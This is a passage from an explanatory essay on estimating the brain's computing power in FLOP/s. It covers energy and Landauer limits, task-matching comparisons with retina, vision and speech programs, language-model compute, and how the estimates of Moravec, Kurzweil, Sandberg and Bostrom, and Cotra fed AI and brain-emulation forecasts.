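There is some reason to think useful operations erase bits. The physicist Jess Riedel pointed out to Carlsmith that perception discards a huge amount of information. Trillions of photons reach the eye, and the brain has to extract from them something as simple as which way to dodge a rock. Another physicist, Jared Kaplan, expected about one erasure per operation in computing systems generally.

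In principle, a computer can do any calculation without erasing anything, usually by keeping enough information to run the steps backwards. For example, factoring a number like RSA-240 takes centuries of processor time but loses no information, because multiplying the factors gives the number back. Paul Christiano said that if useful reversible mechanisms were available to evolution, brains might have relied on them from the start.

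Carlsmith is more persuaded by a version of the argument based on energy alone, not erasure. One ATP molecule releases about 25 kT, or 36 times Landauer's minimum. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules for each FLOP's worth of useful computation. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second, so on his view 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's useful computation. Computing with less energy than Landauer's minimum per operation would take extraordinarily precise hardware, and the brain's parts are large, warm and noisy.

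Some biological machinery is very efficient, though. A cell building a protein uses only about ten times the Landauer minimum to add each amino acid. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, told Carlsmith that the brain might contain nearly reversible processes that contribute to its computing.

Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that the brain's tasks require more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, but he does not regard this as a hard physical bound. The assumption that one FLOP is enough for each operation seems especially questionable. A step that erases a single bit may result from complicated physics, and Landauer's principle does not limit how hard that physics is to calculate.

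### Energy for computing and for communication

Neuroscientists usually divide the brain's energy use by biological process, as in the budgets behind the firing-rate estimates. Levy and Calvert instead divided it between computation and communication. They counted the energy used for spikes and for the other parts of carrying signals as communication, so computation is mainly the work of combining a neuron's inputs.

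Levy and Calvert's *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020) estimates that computation uses 0.2 watts of ATP and long-distance communication uses more than 20 times that. Their revised version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* (2021), gives 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication, a ratio of 35.

At Landauer's minimum, 0.1 watts would allow about 3 × 10^19 erasures per second. But Levy and Calvert also estimate that neurons compute about 10^8 times less efficiently than the ideal, which reduces the figure to roughly 3 × 10^11 bits per second. In the first version of their paper, they reach a similar result differently, by estimating that each neuron processes at least 7 bits per second, or about 10^11 bits per second for the cortex's 16 billion neurons.

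These figures depend heavily on what counts as computation. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) separated computation from communication within the neuron and assigned 99.998% of its energy use to communication. They predicted that one aspect of the remaining computation runs close to the physical limit. A neuron's energy efficiency can therefore appear 10^8 times worse than ideal or nearly perfect, depending on the definition. The finding that communication uses much more energy than computation is more secure than any particular ratio.

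Using a lot of energy for communication doesn't necessarily make the brain wasteful. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures showing that computer hardware uses about 20 femtojoules to add two 32-bit numbers but 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much, to fetch them from memory. Jake Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain's wiring is within about a factor of ten of the practical limit on signalling energy. If he is right, Landauer's minimum is a poor standard for judging a brain that has to send signals over centimetres.

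### Comparing the limit with an emulation

The highest of the three workshop estimates, 10^25 FLOP/s, is for an emulation that tracks small molecules. That is about 1,400 times the 7 × 10^21 bits the brain could erase per second if it spent all its energy on erasure with perfect efficiency. At least 99.9% of the emulation's operations therefore can't correspond to irreversible steps in the brain. Most of the emulation's operations calculate how concentrations and voltages change. For example, the program finds the sodium current through a channel by multiplying a conductance by a voltage difference, a calculation the cell doesn't perform.

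Landauer's limit can't show this for less detailed emulations, because the 10^19 FLOP/s needed to update every synapse at every time step is well below it. The brain's actual energy use is more informative. If each of those operations used as much energy as one of Meier's synaptic events, the brain would need 100,000 watts.

Confusing an emulation's operations with the brain's own can make the brain look far more efficient than it is. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) treats 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s, an estimate based on its simulation method, as the brain's maximum computing power. It assumes that each FLOP erases 128 bits, because double-precision arithmetic uses two 64-bit numbers, and calculates a minimum power of 2.37 watts. It concludes that the brain's computing and communication use about 3 watts, only 1.26 times the Landauer limit. The same method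 applied to the 10^25 FLOP/s emulation would give the brain a minimum power of nearly four megawatts.

Sandberg makes a similar comparison when he calls synapses "fairly computationally efficient". He notes that a Hodgkin-Huxley compartment takes 1.2 million FLOPs per simulated second, while his energy limit allows about 20 million erasures per synapse per second. But a synapse that receives one spike per second doesn't perform 1.2 million operations just because a model of it does. If he had used Izhikevich's simpler equations, the same synapse would have seemed nearly 100 times less efficient.

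Another estimate in Sandberg's paper avoids this problem because it is based on how much information a network of neurons loses as it runs, not on how many operations a programmer needs to simulate it. Some of the network's states become more alike over time, until nobody could work out which one it started from. In one simple model, this loss came to about one bit per neuron per spike. For 10^11 neurons firing once a second, that is 10^11 bits per second. Erasing them at Landauer's minimum would take only 3 × 10^-10 watts, which Sandberg calls a very weak bound.

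### Processes that use little energy but are hard to calculate

Landauer's principle limits how much information a system can lose, but not how much the system can change. The molecules in a sealed litre bottle of air collide about 10^32 times per second without any power supply, but a computer would need far more than 10^32 FLOP/s to track the molecules. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) notes that the limit doesn't apply to computations that lose no information, including those done by reversible molecular machines.

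Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* derives a much higher limit from how fast matter can change from one state to another, given all the energy it contains. For one kilogram, the limit is about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. This is nearly 29 orders of magnitude above Landauer's limit, because the brain contains vastly more energy than it uses each second.

The brain uses molecular motion that it doesn't power directly. Transmitter molecules cross a synapse by diffusion, and heat constantly jostles proteins from one shape to another. The cell uses ATP to pack the transmitter and maintain its ion gradients, but not to drive each molecular collision. We can't determine from energy measurements whether an emulation would have to calculate each collision or only the collisions' average effects and random variation.

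Learning is a more realistic example of why a process's share of the brain's energy is a poor guide to its share of an emulation's computing. *Information thermodynamics* (2024) reports that the chemical signalling behind synaptic change uses about 4% to 11% as much energy as synaptic transmission at low firing rates. But simulating that signalling by tracking 200 substances at every synapse in steps of 0.1 milliseconds would take about 200 times as much computing as the rest of a simulation that updates every synapse at every step.

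Landauer's principle limits how many irreversible operations the brain can perform on its 20 watts, but not how many operations an emulation can need, because an emulation draws its energy from the computer's power supply. The V100 processors that Carlsmith used for comparison draw about 300 watts for 10^14 FLOP/s. At that efficiency, an emulation needing 10^25 FLOP/s would use 30 terawatts, which is more than humanity's total power consumption.

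## Estimates from machines that do the same task

A program that transcribes speech or recognises a face does a job that part of the brain also does. If we know how much computing the program needs and what share of the brain does that job, we can estimate the computing needed to match the whole brain:

whole-brain estimate = FLOP/s of the program ÷ share of the brain that does the same job

Kurzweil based his estimate of 10^14 to 10^15 calculations per second on machines that do the same task as part of the brain, an approach Carlsmith calls the functional method. It requires no theory of what happens inside a neuron, but it estimates only the compute needed to match the brain's task performance, not the compute needed to emulate the brain.

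### Moravec's retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known estimate of this kind. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million axons carry its output to the brain. They belong to ganglion cells, each of which reports how light varies over space or time in one small patch of the image. Moravec counted this as a million detections of edges and motion, repeated ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

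10^6 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second.

He put the brain's volume at 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times the retina's, which gives

10^9 × 10^5 = 10^14 instructions per second.

An instruction isn't exactly a FLOP, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

This comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons. Moravec wrote that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. Even a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4,000 to 40,000 FLOPs per second. He had in mind very efficient programs that do the combined job of about a thousand neurons. At best, the calculation shows how much computing is enough, because the 100 instructions are what his programs happened to need. It doesn't establish the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic a brain's behaviour, which is how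 Moravec rates brains in the same chapter.

Moravec also checked the result against an estimate of the brain's memory. If each of 10^14 synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have long had about one megabyte for every million instructions per second, which again gives 10^14 instructions per second. However, he attributes that ratio to what customers want from a computer, so it is weak evidence about brains. His journal article on the same estimate, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), cites computer chess as further support, but chess is also a doubtful guide because evolution didn't shape the brain to play it.

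### Three figures for one retina

Moravec's programs did only part of what a retina does. Carlsmith notes that a retina also anticipates motion, signals when an expected flash does not appear, adapts to different light levels and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements.

Newer programs are built to predict the ganglion cells' spikes. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer network on recordings from salamander retinas. Its predictions for natural scenes had a correlation above 0.7 with the real responses, when the retina's own reliability was only 0.8. The network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict one cell, but most of that work is shared, so predicting 2,500 cells takes hardly more. That is about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^13 for a million cells. If only ten cells shared the work, as in a typical experiment, the estimate for a million cells would be 2 × 10^15.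 A network that Batty and colleagues (2017) trained on primate cells implies about 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole retina if no work is shared.

Simulating the cells themselves takes far more computing. A post in a Physics Forums thread, also called *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, quotes a 1985 *Byte* magazine article by John Stevens. He wrote that simulating ten milliseconds of one retinal cell meant solving about 500 equations 100 times, which would take a Cray supercomputer at least several minutes. Assuming three minutes at 10^8 FLOP/s, simulating one cell in real time would take about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and ten million such cells would take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

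| What the program does | FLOP/s for one retina |
| --- | --- |
| Detects edges and motion | 10^9 |
| Predicts the ganglion cells' spikes | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Solves equations for every cell | About 2 × 10^19 |

These figures, all for the same small piece of tissue, differ by ten orders of magnitude. The first is for a program that does some of the retina's work, and the last is for something close to an emulation.

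Carlsmith suspects that the figure in the middle row is higher than the retina's task requires. Image-recognition networks typically take in colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, and they probably detect edges as part of classifying them. One such network can classify ten pictures a second using about 10^10 FLOP/s. The salamander network doesn't recognise images, yet it needs twice as much computing to process a black-and-white patch of 50 by 50 pixels.

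### From the retina to the brain

Moravec scaled up from the retina to the brain by volume, but the two can be compared in other ways. The table applies the scaling factors that Carlsmith collected.

| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's 10^9 | From the spike-predicting networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^19 |
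| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^18 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^20 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 |

The retina's volume is uncertain. Moravec described it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. Sarpeshkar's measurements give 0.4 cubic centimetres. If the larger figure is right, the brain has only about 4,000 times the retina's volume, and Moravec's estimate falls from 10^14 to 4 × 10^12.

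In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) explains that in the 1980s he scaled from the retina to the brain by neuron count and got 10^13. He later scaled by volume instead because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised the estimate to 10^14. Anders Sandberg objected that the two tissues are built too differently to compare by volume, and preferred neuron count.

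Synapses seem a better basis than either if most of the work is combining signals. But the scaling factor depends on a count of a billion synapses in the retina, and Carlsmith wasn't sure where that number came from. The problem with using energy is that much of the retina's energy goes to detecting light, which most of the brain doesn't do. A factor of 4,000 implies that the retina uses about 5 milliwatts, and Sarpeshkar estimates that the rods, which detect dim light, use about 2 milliwatts of that in the dark.

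Whichever basis we choose, we assume that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per unit as the retina. The retina is more specialised than the cortex. Its signals flow mostly in one direction, and it probably changes less with experience, so an estimate based on it may leave out much of the computing that learning requires. Moravec thought such an estimate would instead be too high, because he expected evolution to have packed more computing into the retina than into average brain tissue, given how much vision matters for survival. Several of the retina researchers Carlsmith consulted were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina.

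### Networks that recognise images

Carlsmith also applied the method to the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. He compared it with EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person. The network needs 10^9 FLOPs per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, and at that rate the network needs 10^10 FLOP/s.

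To scale this up, he needed two more numbers. One is the share of the visual cortex's capacity that goes to this kind of recognition. The other is how much more computing a network would need to recognise images as well as people do in every respect. His middle estimate uses 1% for the share and a factor of 100 for the shortfall. He puts the visual cortex at 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so 1% of it is 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain:

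10^10 × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

| | Share of visual cortex | Factor for the shortfall | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 10% | 10 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 1% | 100 | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 0.3% | 1,000 | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith calls both numbers "very made-up". The factor of 10 allows for people receiving more input than the network, since the optic nerve has about a million fibres and the network has only 150,000 inputs. The factor of 100 is roughly the extra computing used by a larger network that handles unfamiliar photographs better. The factor of 1,000 multiplies that by another 10, without any particular evidence.

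Networks trained only to classify images can predict neural activity in the visual cortex, which is some reason to think the two do similar work. In a study of the monkey's primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, one such network accounted for 51.6% of the variation in spiking that any model of the image could explain. But the image accounted for more than 15% of the total variation in only about half of the neurons, and the average for that half was about 28%. Multiplying 51.6%, 28% and one half suggests that the network accounted for roughly 7% of the activity in the area. Even this figure doesn't measure the share of the brain's work that the network does, since a model can predict activity for trivial reasons.

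The visual cortex also does much more than name objects. In mice, its activity reflects how the animal is moving and where it thinks it is in a maze. The visual cortex also fills in missing parts of a moving image. It keeps learning, whereas the weights of a typical image classifier stay fixed after training.

Carlsmith doubts that the share has a true value. He compares estimating it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. That question may have no sensible answer, though we might want to say at least a millionth. I think this is the most serious problem with the visual cortex estimate, because better measurements wouldn't solve it.

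### Drexler's comparisons

In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler applied the same reasoning to other narrow tasks that software could do about as well as people. Carlsmith lists two of Drexler's comparisons and one of Kurzweil's.

| Task | Program | FLOP/s | Assumed share of brain | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcribing speech (Drexler) | Baidu's Deep Speech 2 | 10^9 | More than 0.1% | 10^12 |
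| Translating (Drexler) | Google's neural translation system | 10^11 | 1% | 10^13 |
| Locating sounds (Kurzweil) | Lloyd Watts's auditory model | 10^11 | 0.1% | 10^14 |

From several such comparisons, AI Impacts reports, Drexler concluded that the brain's "basic functional capacity" is less than 10^15 FLOP/s.

The estimates depend on judgements about what counts as the same task. Google's system needs 10^11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence a second. If a human interpreter takes five seconds per sentence, the program could match that speed with 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, and the whole-brain estimate would fall to 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s. But a person who transcribes speech usually also understands it, remembers it and notices the speaker's mood. If transcription occupies only 0.01% of the brain, the speech estimate rises from 10^12 to 10^13 FLOP/s.

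The method also suffers from a selection effect, because it can only use tasks that computers already do well, and programmers tend to master tasks that need little computing before those that need a lot. In 2019, no program could run a company or raise a child, so the method could not cover those tasks. If such tasks need much more computing per unit of brain, estimates based on speech and translation will be too low for the whole brain.

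### How a better program changes the estimate

Because the method starts from a program, its result changes when someone writes a better one. Carlsmith mentions EfficientDet-D7, a network that finds and labels objects in a picture. It was more accurate than the previous best network while using 13 times fewer FLOPs, about 3.25 × 10^11 per image. Suppose finding objects ten times a second occupies 1% of the brain. The new network then gives

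3.25 × 10^11 × 10 ÷ 0.01 = 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

The older network would have given an estimate of 4.2 × 10^15. A change in software would therefore have cut the brain's estimated computing power 13-fold, even though the brain's event count stayed the same.

Estimates of this kind fall as programs become more efficient, but may rise as programs do more of the task. For example, the larger network behind Carlsmith's factor of 100 generalises better to real-world photographs than EfficientNet-B2, but uses about a hundred times as much computing. The estimates would stop changing only once programs did the whole task with nearly the least computing possible, and nobody knows how to tell when that has happened.

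### Carlsmith's overall judgement

Carlsmith gives the functional method less weight than the mechanistic method, which he uses to estimate a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He treats the visual cortex estimates as weak evidence that this range isn't much too low. Networks that predict retinal spikes suggest higher numbers, but he considers them even weaker evidence.

He also mentions a comparison based on communication. Paul Christiano roughly estimated that the brain moves 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. A V100 processor moves 10 to 300 times as much, so if brains and processors balance communication and arithmetic in a similar way, the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s might be enough to match the brain. The same reasoning applied to memory gives a much higher figure. Storing one byte for each of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would take about 3,000 to 30,000 V100s,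 which together provide 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

Taking all his methods together, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. Both estimates are compatible with a 40% chance that the requirement lies between those figures. He is more persuaded by the arguments that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is more than enough than by the arguments that it is too little, but adds that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is necessary.

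Carlsmith's estimates concern whether a computer could do the brain's tasks given the right software. They don't measure how hard it is to produce that software, which in machine learning usually means training it. ResNet-152, another image classifier, needs about 10^10 FLOPs to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, played about five million games against itself during training. A laboratory could therefore own a computer powerful enough to run a system as capable as a person but lack the data, computing power or knowledge to create that system.

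Moravec also distinguished between training a program and running it. He expected large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as one that fits in a robot, to do the learning and copy the results into many smaller machines.

### What current AI models can show

Language models make the comparison tempting because they do so many different tasks. We can estimate the computing they need in the same way as for other neural networks. A model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and for each token it does roughly one multiplication and one addition with every parameter it uses. Suppose a model uses 10^11 parameters per token. (Companies often don't publish the number for their largest models.) It then needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOPs per token, plus some extra for keeping track of earlier text. At three tokens a second, about the speed of ordinary speech,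 that comes to

2 × 10^11 × 3 = 6 × 10^11 FLOP/s.

This is less than a thousandth of Carlsmith's 10^15. Even with ten times as many parameters, the model would need less than a hundredth of his figure.

Comparing compute per second can mislead, though, because a model may write a lot before it answers, so it is better to compare whole tasks. A person who works on a problem for an hour at 10^15 FLOP/s would use 3.6 × 10^18 FLOPs. A model that writes 100,000 tokens on the same problem uses 2 × 10^16 FLOPs, or 180 times less. But if the model needs 180 attempts to produce one good answer, the totals are equal.

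*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AIs could think 10,000 times faster than people even if the work of one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations. It says explicitly that a thousand is not a prediction of what fully simulating a neuron would take. The argument is about how quickly transistors can work through a sequence of steps, not how many FLOP/s a machine needs to match a person. A machine can finish each step sooner and still need an enormous number of transistors working in parallel.

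Scaling up by brain size also doesn't make sense for a language model, because it has no obvious counterpart in the brain. Comparing the model to a whole brain ignores everything it does badly, but to compare it to part of one, we have to estimate how much of the brain is used for tasks as varied as writing code, summarising a contract and discussing a novel.

Current models do some of these tasks better than nearly everyone but are still unreliable at others, especially long projects. When a model matches people at a task, the computing it used was enough for that task. Task-matching compute must be enough for the most demanding task, so we can't conclude that 10^12 FLOP/s is sufficient because a model running on that much beats experts at mathematics. If a model of the same size falls short at another task, such as running a business, we can't tell from the result whether it needed more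 computing, better training or a different design.

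## How forecasts have used and confused the figures

Since at least the 1970s, forecasters have turned estimates of the brain's computing power into dates. They choose a number of operations per second, extend a graph of computer performance until it reaches that number, and read off the year. That year applies only to hardware, since software and brain scanning develop on separate timelines.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

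In 2004, Moravec described how his forecasts had changed over thirty years. In 1974 he estimated that the brain performs 10^12 switching operations per second, which is roughly an event count. He thought an Apollo-scale project could build a computer that fast in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. In the 1980s he changed to task-matching compute, scaled up from robot vision programs to 10^13, and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by 2020 or 2030. He raised the figure to 10^14 in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* and predicted that cheap machines would reach it in the 2020s.

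Moravec's later hardware forecasts have held up well. He wrote in 1998 that the biggest supercomputers would be more than powerful enough within a decade. Sandberg and Bostrom note that the supercomputer Roadrunner reached 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, 17 times his figure of 10^14. Graphics cards costing about $1,000 reached 10^14 FLOP/s in the early 2020s, at least in low-precision arithmetic.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec projected human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach 10^13 operations per second. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, says they reached that speed in 2008, but according to Moravec, several had reached it by the early 2000s. No program came close to human ability at either date.

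Part of the explanation is the computation needed for training. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, estimates that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 10^23 FLOPs. A computer running at Moravec's 10^14 FLOP/s would need about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, for this.

Moravec also used the word "emulate" in a way that could mislead readers. His figure is for the computing needed to match the brain's performance on tasks, yet he wrote in 2004 of "emulating the brain's function", and Grace (2015) quotes a 2009 article in which he says 100 million MIPS would "emulate the 1,500-gram human brain". A reader who took this literally would expect a $1,000 computer to run a brain emulation in the 2020s, but Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for even a network of simple spiking neurons is 10,000 times higher than Moravec's figure.

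Kurzweil seems to have used his maximum event count for the brain as task-matching compute. According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that a $1,000 computer would match human intelligence in 2023, when it reached 2 × 10^16 operations per second, the same figure as that event count. In 2023, $1,000 bought roughly 10^14 FLOP/s, about 200 times too little. At an average of one spike per second, his event count falls to 10^14 and the hardware forecast comes true, even though the firing rate makes no difference to whether a $1,000 computer can do a person's work.

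### What a mix-up costs in years

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found in 2025 that the performance of leading AI supercomputers was growing 2.5 times a year. At that rate, we can convert any factor between two figures into a delay:

factor of 10^3: log(10^3) ÷ log(2.5) = 3 ÷ 0.398 ≈ 7.5 years

factor of 10^9: log(10^9) ÷ log(2.5) = 9 ÷ 0.398 ≈ 23 years

Someone forecasting when a computer could run a brain emulation might look up "the brain's computing power" and find 10^16. The forecast will be 7.5 years too early if the emulation needs Kurzweil's 10^19, and about 23 years too early if it needs the 10^25 that Sandberg and Bostrom estimate for tracking small molecules. Someone who used an emulation figure to predict AI could be too late by the same amounts.

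The delay also depends on the growth rate. Sandberg and Bostrom measured computing power per dollar and found slower growth, especially for ordinary computers.

| Growth rate | Years per factor of 10 | Factor of 10^3 | Factor of 10^9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2.5 times a year | 2.5 | 7.5 years | 23 years |
| Supercomputers, per dollar (2008 estimate) | 3.7 | 11 years | 33 years |
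| Ordinary computers, per dollar (2008 estimate) | 6.4 | 19 years | 58 years |

Growth is faster in the first row partly because companies kept spending more. Pilz and colleagues found that the cost of the leading machine roughly doubled every year. After 23 years at that rate, the leading machine would cost millions of times as much as the first, so 23 years is a very optimistic estimate.

### The 2008 roadmap and present machines

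Sandberg and Bostrom calculated when $1 million would buy enough computing to emulate a brain at each level of detail, and how much sooner $1 billion would. They gave two dates for each level, one based on supercomputer prices and a later one based on the prices of ordinary computers.

We can compare these dates with the processors in Colossus, the xAI cluster that began running in 2024. Each processor peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. If one costs $30,000, $1 million buys about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s and $1 billion buys about 3 × 10^19, not counting the cost of buildings, networking and power.

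| Emulation and budget | FLOP/s needed | Forecast from supercomputer prices | Forecast from ordinary computers | Share of the need that the budget bought in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spiking neurons, $1 million | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 | 3% |
| Spiking neurons, $1 billion | 10^18 | 2008 | 2023 | 30 times over |
| Ion channels and voltages, $1 million | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 | 0.0003% |
| Ion channels and voltages, $1 billion | 10^22 | 2022 | 2049 | 0.3% |

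Three of the dates based on supercomputer prices have already passed, and all three were too early. In 2020, $1 million bought about 100 V100 processors, or 10^16 FLOP/s at most, a hundredth of what the 2019 date required. The assumed prices seem to have been too low from the start. Sandberg and Bostrom's table lists $1 million as buying 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, with a note about Roadrunner, but Roadrunner cost around $100 million.

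The more cautious forecast has been more accurate. By 2020, $1 billion would have bought 100,000 V100s, with more than enough nominal capacity for a spiking-neuron emulation, so the forecast date of 2023 was slightly late. Its other dates are still in the future.

Correcting the arithmetic in the roadmap's estimates raises the requirement for spiking neurons to 10^19 FLOP/s and lowers the requirement for ion channels to 10^21. The date for spiking neurons moves later and the date for ion channels moves earlier, each by four to six years. On the corrected figures, $1 billion still buys enough computing for spiking neurons, but only 3% of the computing required for ion channels.

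The largest machines cost more than $1 billion, so they are further ahead. Colossus started with about 10^20 FLOP/s, which is 100 times the original requirement for spiking neurons and 1% of the requirement for ion channels. If the computing power of leading machines keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 a year from there, it will reach 10^21 FLOP/s in about 2027 and 10^22, the ion-channel requirement, in about 2030. LineShine, the Shenzhen supercomputer, also exceeds the original requirement for spiking neurons, with a peak of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

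These are nominal capacities, and large brain simulations have used less than 2% of them. At that efficiency, a program that needs 10^18 operations per second would take up at least half of the original Colossus. Still, the hardware for the simplest kind of neuron-by-neuron emulation exists or very nearly exists.

### Why the hardware hasn't brought an emulation

Nobody has the brain data to run on these machines. Zanichelli and colleagues describe current models as "severely data-constrained". Datasets that combine the wiring and the activity of the same individual are extremely rare. No method has yet recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Many different settings of a model often fit even good recordings, so researchers also have to stimulate or silence particular cells and see what changes.

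The cost of mapping the wiring has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first complete map of a worm's nervous system to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. But at $100 each, mapping the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, thousands of times the cost of the processors in Colossus. Mammalian neurons are also larger and more complicated, and people still have to correct the software's tracing errors. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

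The fruit fly shows that computers can be powerful enough to simulate a brain years before the necessary data exist. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that computers could already simulate the brains of snails, ants and fruit flies, even with compartment models. Shiu's whole-brain fly model uses much simpler neurons, but it came out only in 2024 because it needed a map of the brain's wiring.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, treated hardware as one of several requirements for emulation. His program generated 100,000 possible futures. In each one it picked a level of detail at random, usually close to ion channels and voltages, and a budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It also drew dates for adequate computers, for scanning a human brain, and for understanding how to turn the scan into a working model, and it took the latest of these as the date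 of emulation.

The median date was 2064, with half of the successful scenarios falling between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% came before 2040. Hardware arrived last in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With a different set of historical computer prices, the median moved only to 2059, but neuroscience became the most common bottleneck, at 51%. Hardware never became good enough for an emulation in 51% of all scenarios using the second set of prices, compared with 20% using the first.

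It is too early to check Sandberg's dates, and he says the model mostly combines his own guesses. The results show that a forecast based on the computing an emulation needs gives the earliest possible date, and only if its hardware trend is right. For emulations of spiking neurons, the hardware arrived before the data. Emulations that include ion channels may still lack both the hardware and the data.

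### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used brain figures to forecast AI that would transform society. She started from task-matching compute, but mainly wanted to estimate the computation needed to train such a system, which is a total number of FLOPs rather than a rate. A brain that does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s would use 10^24 FLOPs in 32 years. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* cites an Epoch AI estimate that training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much.

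Cotra made several such guesses, called anchors, because nobody knew how much training AI would need. For some, she assumed a model about the size of a brain and varied how much experience it needed for each thing it had to learn. For another, she counted all the computation in animal brains over evolutionary history. She weighted the anchors and compared the results with trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms. According to Alexander's earlier essay *Biological Anchors*, she got a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

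Alexander now considers the 2050s too late. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. Alexander mostly blames her estimate of how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed for training. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers and then assumed slower progress than it found. She expected "effective compute", which combines extra hardware with better algorithms, to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7.

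Alexander describes the gap as twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it would take about 22 years from 2020 with steady growth of 3.6 times a year, or about 12 years with growth of 10.7 times a year. At the faster rate, a 1,000-fold error in the brain figure would shift the date by only three years, so Cotra's choice of growth rate mattered more than her choice of brain figure. This doesn't apply to emulation, because better ways of training neural networks don't reduce the arithmetic in a neuron's equations.

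When another analyst put the measured growth rates into an updated version of the model, it gave a date of 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that most of the method was sound. But so far we know only that the new date agrees with current opinion, which could also be wrong.

Alexander also found that removing every anchor except the most plausible brain-based one barely changed the result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that this should not reassure us, because if Cotra's method could produce the evolutionary anchor, we should doubt the other anchors too. More than 90% of the evolutionary total comes from nematode worms, whose nervous systems have little to do with how human intelligence arose.

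### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks the whole approach is mistaken. He argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind takes at each level of knowledge. We can graph the first, but have no good way to graph the others. The brain is a single data point, and evolution found its design by methods very unlike an engineer's.

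Yudkowsky draws an analogy with energy. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He expects them to use computation just as differently, and says that a forecast based on computation seems reasonable only because we know less about how they use it.

Yudkowsky expects that a good enough engineer could build a human-level mind that uses fewer operations than the brain. Neurons are slow, so the brain has to do huge numbers of things at once, while a computer can do a billion steps one after another. But he thinks copying a particular person might require simulating the flow of neurotransmitters in extra detail. His objection to using task-matching compute to predict AI therefore doesn't show that emulation needs less computing.

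His essay is a dialogue in which an imaginary Moravec makes one of the better replies. The character argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so once engineers have as much computing power as a brain, it shouldn't be terribly hard for them to find a way to use it. On this view, the brain figure marks roughly when a shortage of hardware stops being a good excuse for not having human-level AI.

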